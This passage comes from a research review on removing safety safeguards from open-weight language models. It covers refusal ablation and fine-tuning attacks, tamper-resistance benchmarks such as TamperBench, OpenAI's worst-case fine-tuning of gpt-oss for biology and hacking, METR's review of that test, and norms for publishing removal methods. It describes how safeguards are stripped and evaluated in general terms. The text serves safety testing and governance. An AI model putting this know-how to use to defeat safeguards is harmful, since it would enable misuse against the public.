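Researchers who publish removal methods have handled the risk of misuse differently. Lermen and colleagues withheld the most, which may have made sense in 2023, when few people had tried to remove the safeguards from a model that large. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge in a dual-use statement that work meant to improve testing could also inform attackers. They argue that their attack uses only public data and standard operations, so anyone with the weights could already carry it out. This is Shevlane and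 Dafoe's point about what attackers already have, and it is convincing for plain fine-tuning.

*Ablating Safety* (2026), a paper about removing refusals for legitimate security work, falls somewhere between the two. Its release plan includes its code, cleaned data and redacted answers. It also sets rules in advance for interpreting its results. If removing refusals for authorised work also makes the model more willing to help with misuse, the paper will report the removal as unsafe.

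| Paper | Held back | Published or planned for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | Altered weights, training data, exact method | Results and cost |
| Zloczower and colleagues | Protected and attacked models, harmful answers | Average scores, training and evaluation code |
| *Ablating Safety* | Unredacted answers, uncleaned data | Code, cleaned data, summary tables |
| Lin and colleagues | Nothing mentioned in the release plan | List of uncensored models and datasets, search code, catalogue of applications |

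Withholding an altered model does little to prevent misuse if the code and public data needed to recreate it are available, though it does stop people who can't run the code. Withholding the protected models is harder to justify, because they are safer than the originals and outsiders need them to check whether a defence failed because of its design or because the testers built it badly.

Lin and colleagues studied misuse and proposed no removal method, but their release plan may be the riskiest of the four. A list of more than 11,000 uncensored models would help hosting sites find them, but it would also help anyone else looking for one. 10a Labs raises the same problem by naming the accounts and tools it studied.

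Withholding code also offers less protection than it used to. Fang and colleagues' AI agents took about 28 minutes on average to rebuild a published jailbreak, and for eight of the attacks the agents had only the text of the paper.

Conference rules may not cover the removal method itself. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) includes a submission checklist with a question about whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The question would apparently not apply to a paper that explained a removal method in full but released no data or model, although other parts of the checklist may cover harmful consequences more broadly.

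### Openness and restraint

The argument for openness starts with the fact that developers often trust safeguards that don't work. Qi and colleagues could find the problem with RepNoise's published results only because its developers had released their model and code. If testers had kept such findings private, other developers might have released dangerous models, believing that similar safeguards would hold. Casper and colleagues therefore argue that a rigorous science of open-weight safety needs open research, methods and evaluations as well as open weights.

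Withholding new methods also mainly restricts people who follow rules. Criminals can use methods public since 2023, while a doctoral student without contacts at a large company might lose access to the material needed to test that company's claims. Altered models have legitimate uses, too. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) used downloaded versions of four models with refusals removed to test how looking up documents affects a model's safety with and without its safeguards. WXXI News reports that police may use such models to simulate terrorist attacks. The automated program's author told NPR that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. People who don't trust a few companies to decide what everyone may ask will find this persuasive, whatever they think of his program.

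The argument for restraint is that nobody can take back a dangerous method once it is published, or repair the downloaded models it works on. Defenders gain little from another demonstration of a weakness they already know about. Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that large technology companies, which will often have to build the defences, are among those most able to discover such weaknesses themselves. Less skilled people gain more, especially once somebody turns a paper into a program that anyone can run.

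Shevlane and Dafoe add that researchers should judge a whole line of research rather than just one paper. An attack that is harmless on a small model may work on a far more capable one three years later. A difficult procedure may also become a single command, as refusal-direction ablation already has. Its discoverers could not have prevented this by withholding their code, because others could build on the idea alone.

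The arguments for openness and restraint are both sound, but they apply to different papers. Openness is easiest to defend for tests of a claimed safeguard, as long as attackers can still get an unprotected model of similar ability. Restraint is easiest to defend for ready-made tools and for methods that would add dangerous knowledge to a capable model that never had it. A paper that tests an ordinary variant of a known method on a small Llama model provides little support for either argument. Leaving out its ready-to-run code would barely affect safeguard developers, who mainly need to know that the method works and roughly why. Researchers comparing attacks would lose more, since they would have to rebuild the method from its description.

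## How could attacks and defences be reviewed, tested and published better?

Independent testers found that developers of tamper-resistant safeguards had run their test attacks only once, stopped them early or tried only one kind. Researchers and safety organisations have proposed ways to avoid these mistakes, and some have built software to help. Most of the proposals are about testing safeguards, and few are about peer review.

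### Measuring harm and ability together

A defence paper may report one harmfulness score after an attack of fixed length. A low score could mean that the model stayed safe, that the attack ruined its general ability, or that the testers ran the attack badly. Zloczower and colleagues could tell these cases apart in their longer-training experiment because they scored harmfulness and general ability at intervals and ran the same attack on an unprotected copy. If the attack also fails on the unprotected copy, the test gives no evidence about the defence.

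*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the model's score on a test of general ability falls by no more than a tenth of its starting value. Raising the limit to a fifth increased harmfulness scores, most of all for two small Qwen3 models. With no limit, some models scored as harmful but had lost so much ability that they might not have helped anyone do harm.

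A limit on how much ability an attacked model may lose leaves out attackers who would accept a badly damaged model. An attack near the limit may also pass or fail by luck. Hossain and colleagues measured ability with 560 questions. If a model answers 40 per cent of them correctly, the standard error is about 2 points, while a tenth of its score is only 4 points. Reporting the results at several limits, as they also did, makes this less important and takes little extra work, since the altered models already exist.

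Checking a model throughout an attack means scoring thousands of extra answers, and the judge model's errors affect the results of every check. Hossain and colleagues compared their main harmfulness measure with three others and found correlations between 0.54 and 0.71, so another measure could rank some attacks or models differently.

The attacker's effort has no agreed unit either, so a developer could report whichever unit makes the safeguard look strongest. It would be better to report the effort in every unit that is easy to record.

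### Testing several kinds of tampering

Kuo and colleagues found that SEAM, a defence designed to resist fine-tuning, did little to stop attacks that involved no training. Casper and colleagues want evaluations to cover the full range of ways to alter a model. These include deleting some of its weights (pruning), storing them less precisely (quantization), averaging them with those of another model (merging), and training a new model to imitate it (distillation). Researchers have found that each of these can weaken safety. Some are also routine. For example, people often quantize a model so that it runs on an ordinary computer, so a safeguard could fail without anyone attacking it.

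When Casper and colleagues wrote, nobody had tried these methods as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models. Tse and colleagues give a similar list and say a developer's worst-case tests should cover all of it, because open-weight developers can't rely on protections outside the model. They add that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against the methods on their list.

The main obstacle to better testing is the amount of computation it takes. Testing one defence on four models against eight kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each kind and five repeats, takes 6,400 runs, not counting attacks designed specifically for that defence. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive and note that nobody knows which attacks a tester could safely leave out. One large study that found a small set of attacks whose results predict the rest would save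 later teams a lot of work.

A fixed list of attacks also gives developers an incentive to build safeguards that pass the list, a problem Nasr and colleagues found in tests of jailbreak defences. The list can only be a minimum, and someone still has to look for each defence's particular weakness. Under Carlini and colleagues' rule, developers who claim resistance only to fine-tuning need to test only fine-tuning, which takes less work but gives a company little help in deciding whether to release a model.

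### A shared benchmark

Hossain and colleagues compared how the developers of four defences, including TAR, had tested them and found no common standard. They built TamperBench to try to supply one. This free program runs a set of attacks on a model, tries many settings for each and scores all the results the same way. Its maintainers then do most of the work of rebuilding earlier methods.

Hossain and colleagues' main experiment tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. They tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack, about 7,560 runs in all, and kept the most harmful result within the ability limit. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five of the models were versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 with added defences, including TAR and circuit breaking. For these, they used the weights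 that the defences' developers had released, so mistakes in reproducing the defences cannot explain the results.

A study of this size can also show when a conclusion holds for only one family of models. Hossain and colleagues compared the tamper resistance of base models with that of versions that had gone through later training, including safety training. The difference seemed to go in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3, so testing only Llama models could have led to a general rule that the Qwen results contradict.

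Casper and colleagues judged an earlier version of TamperBench and one other toolkit to be useful but incomplete. They said neither covered the full range of tampering or dealt properly with sensitivity to settings. TamperBench now searches over settings, but its coverage is still narrow, since eight of its nine attacks are forms of fine-tuning and the ninth disturbs the model's internal representations. Stephen Casper and Kellin Pelrine worked on both papers, so they were partly criticising their own work.

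Benchmarks can also encourage competition for higher scores, which Schwinn and colleagues blame for a decade of slow progress in image robustness. The risk may be smaller with TamperBench because it reports the worst result across nine attacks, so a developer can't improve the score by blocking only the easiest ones. But developers who know the attacks can still train against all nine.

### A known attack as a measuring tool

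A well-understood removal method is useful for comparing models, even though it is no longer interesting as a discovery. If testers apply the same method to many models, the differences in the results come mostly from the models.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, use known attacks in this way. They work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They define the safety gap as the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Measuring this directly would take realistic dangerous questions with expert answers. No such collection exists, as far as they know, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They therefore multiply two easier measurements:

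effective dangerous capability = accuracy on a knowledge test × share of harmful requests answered.

The knowledge test uses specialist multiple-choice questions that are not themselves dangerous. Dombrowski and colleagues count the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so a tendency to refuse doesn't hide its knowledge. For the second factor, they had a language model write 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks, and published no answers.

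The invented figures below show why the gap can grow with a model's size even when refusals are equally easy to remove.

| Model | Accuracy | Requests answered, safeguards intact | Requests answered, safeguards removed | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing, guesses among four options | 25% | 10% | 95% | 0.21 |
| Small | 40% | 10% | 95% | 0.34 |
| Large | 70% | 10% | 95% | 0.60 |

Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap widened with model size in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models ranged from 0.5 to 405 billion weights.

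The first row of the table shows that the formula would give a gap of 0.21 even for a model that knows nothing, because guessing scores 25 per cent on the knowledge test. Subtracting the score for guessing would fix this. A harder problem is that a model may do well on multiple-choice questions but give poor practical instructions, or the reverse.

The toolkit can remove safeguards only from models with up to about 300 billion weights, so it can't measure the gap in this way for the largest ones. Like TamperBench, it also packages working removal methods for other people to run. This could help misusers, since 10a Labs linked a rise in altered models to a program that automated removal. But that program is already available, so the two research toolkits probably give misusers little extra help.

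### OpenAI's test of its own model

A developer can use the same approach before release, while the result can still change its decision. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b. For earlier releases, developers had mostly reported how often the finished model refused unsafe requests, which is a poor guide to what the model can do after somebody alters it.

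They imagined an attacker with technical skill, strong training software and more than a million dollars to spend on computing, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals fell to nearly zero and the model kept its general abilities, as earlier work would predict. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. For biology, they taught it to use a web browser better and gave it specialist training material. For hacking, they had it practise on 264 puzzles of the kind used in security competitions.

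In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" capability threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had already placed its hosted model o3 below that threshold, so Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals for biology. They also compared the altered model with three open-weight models from other companies, to see how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what people could already download.

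The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On these, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. It was generally the strongest open-weight model in the comparison, though on most tests another open model already scored close to the released gpt-oss.

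Training for hacking raised scores on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and every model failed in the simulated computer networks unless it had hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but probably not when trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's system.

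Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights might add slightly to biological risk but would not substantially advance what open models could do. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests, and the results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

As with any test in which the attack fails, a stronger attack might have succeeded in this study. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data and simple tools. They also didn't try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. On the other hand, they didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated how much gpt-oss added.

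They also warn against comparing each release only with the models already available, because several releases could each add a little risk and together add a lot. Tse and colleagues make the same point and ask developers to review the total risk added so far.

### What an outside reviewer could check

OpenAI had reasons to want a reassuring result, so outside review matters. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR's table adds up to eight, apparently because METR considers one of the urgent ones only partly addressed.

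Some recommendations led OpenAI to change its tests. It replaced a version of the protocol test that overestimated models' performance with a corrected one, and it added training material aimed at protocol errors. The protocol test mattered more than the other three biology evaluations because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on those.

METR's one remaining complaint was that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI told METR that it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, fixed in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see that the altered gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but they can't check how far o3 was from the threshold. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them unchanged from one model to the next, or at least share any changes with outside reviewers before testing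 begins.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and it didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its post. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft.

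METR also notes a case the study left out. A biology company could heavily retrain the model for legitimate research and publish the new version, and other people could then misuse it. That version could be more capable than anything the study's imagined attacker could produce.

Few developers could copy the whole exercise, since OpenAI used its best training methods and assumed a budget of over a million dollars. A smaller developer could still afford the first stage, which is to remove the refusals and rerun the ordinary capability tests. However, a cheap test can give false comfort, because a weak attack can miss dangers that a stronger one would find.

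### What developers report

Casper and colleagues looked at the documents for ten widely downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025, each from a different organisation. The documents for six families mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety. Only those for gpt-oss reported tests of deliberate tampering, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways to trace altered copies. The documents for a further group of image and video models, which people commonly use to make deepfakes, reported no tampering tests.

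These counts cover only what developers wrote, so they may miss tests that developers ran but didn't publish. Casper and colleagues say the table is not a scorecard. But users and outside researchers can't rely on an unpublished test. Dombrowski and colleagues give the example of Meta, which said it had assessed Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but didn't report the methods or results.

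The survey ends in October 2025, and practice has changed a little since then. Z.AI reported nothing in any of the five categories for GLM-4.5, but it later released GLM-5.3 in stages and helped write the risk framework by Tse and colleagues.

That framework asks for more than most developers have reported. It treats capability testing under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before release, and it wants auditors to have full access to the weights and internal activity. Developers should repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, the model's design or the tools it can use. The framework then sorts models into three zones:

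- In the green zone, a developer may publish the weights, provided that the risk is acceptable for altered versions too.
- In the yellow zone, it should restrict access or release the model in stages.
- In the red zone, it should suspend the release.

Under the framework, which is voluntary, developers place a model by weighing its capabilities, the likely attackers, the conditions of use and society's ability to cope. Two developers could weigh these factors differently and so place the same model differently. METR's complaint about OpenAI would apply here too unless developers publish their reasoning.

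The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, says that major developers have begun to use some of the new protective techniques, but it lists their real-world effectiveness as a key gap in the evidence. It adds that safeguards are still hard to evaluate reliably. This supports requiring tests before release, but also giving little weight to a pass until the tests improve.

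### Credit for replications and negative results

Better tests will not change much if researchers gain nothing by running them. Casper and colleagues describe work on safeguards for open models as risky and offering limited reward, because any safeguard can be defeated with enough effort. Researchers gain even less from confirming that someone else's defence works.

Venues could accept replications and failed attacks, as the title of *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* suggests. This would add to reviewers' workload, and AI agents could make weak replications very easy to produce. A careless tester might also wrongly confirm a bad defence by attacking it too weakly. Reviewers could guard against this by asking testers to run the same attack on an unprotected model and to use the weights the defence's developers released. They could also ask researchers to state in advance what result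 would count as a failure, which is close to what METR wants from companies.

Leading venues have accepted some of this work. The data-mining conference KDD accepted TamperBench in 2026. In the same year, ICLR accepted *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* as a poster, although its main finding was that an attack fell short. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published Casper and colleagues' review of open problems. But these are decisions about individual papers, and each paper offered something new, such as a tool or a first test of its kind, so they don't show that a plain replication would be accepted.

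The recent rule changes at ICML and ICLR deal with AI-written reviews and the number of submissions. They may give reviewers more time, but they don't require a defence paper to include repeated runs, longer attacks or an unprotected model for comparison. It is unclear whether any major venue has adopted such a requirement for research on tampering. A conference could easily write one, but it would add weeks of computing for some authors and might shut out small groups unless shared tools reduced the computing needed.

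Some obstacles are outside conferences' control. Casper and colleagues report that some major developers of open-weight models don't consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and that some impose legal terms or technical barriers against testing their safeguards. A doctoral student who wants to repeat a company's test may therefore need legal advice.
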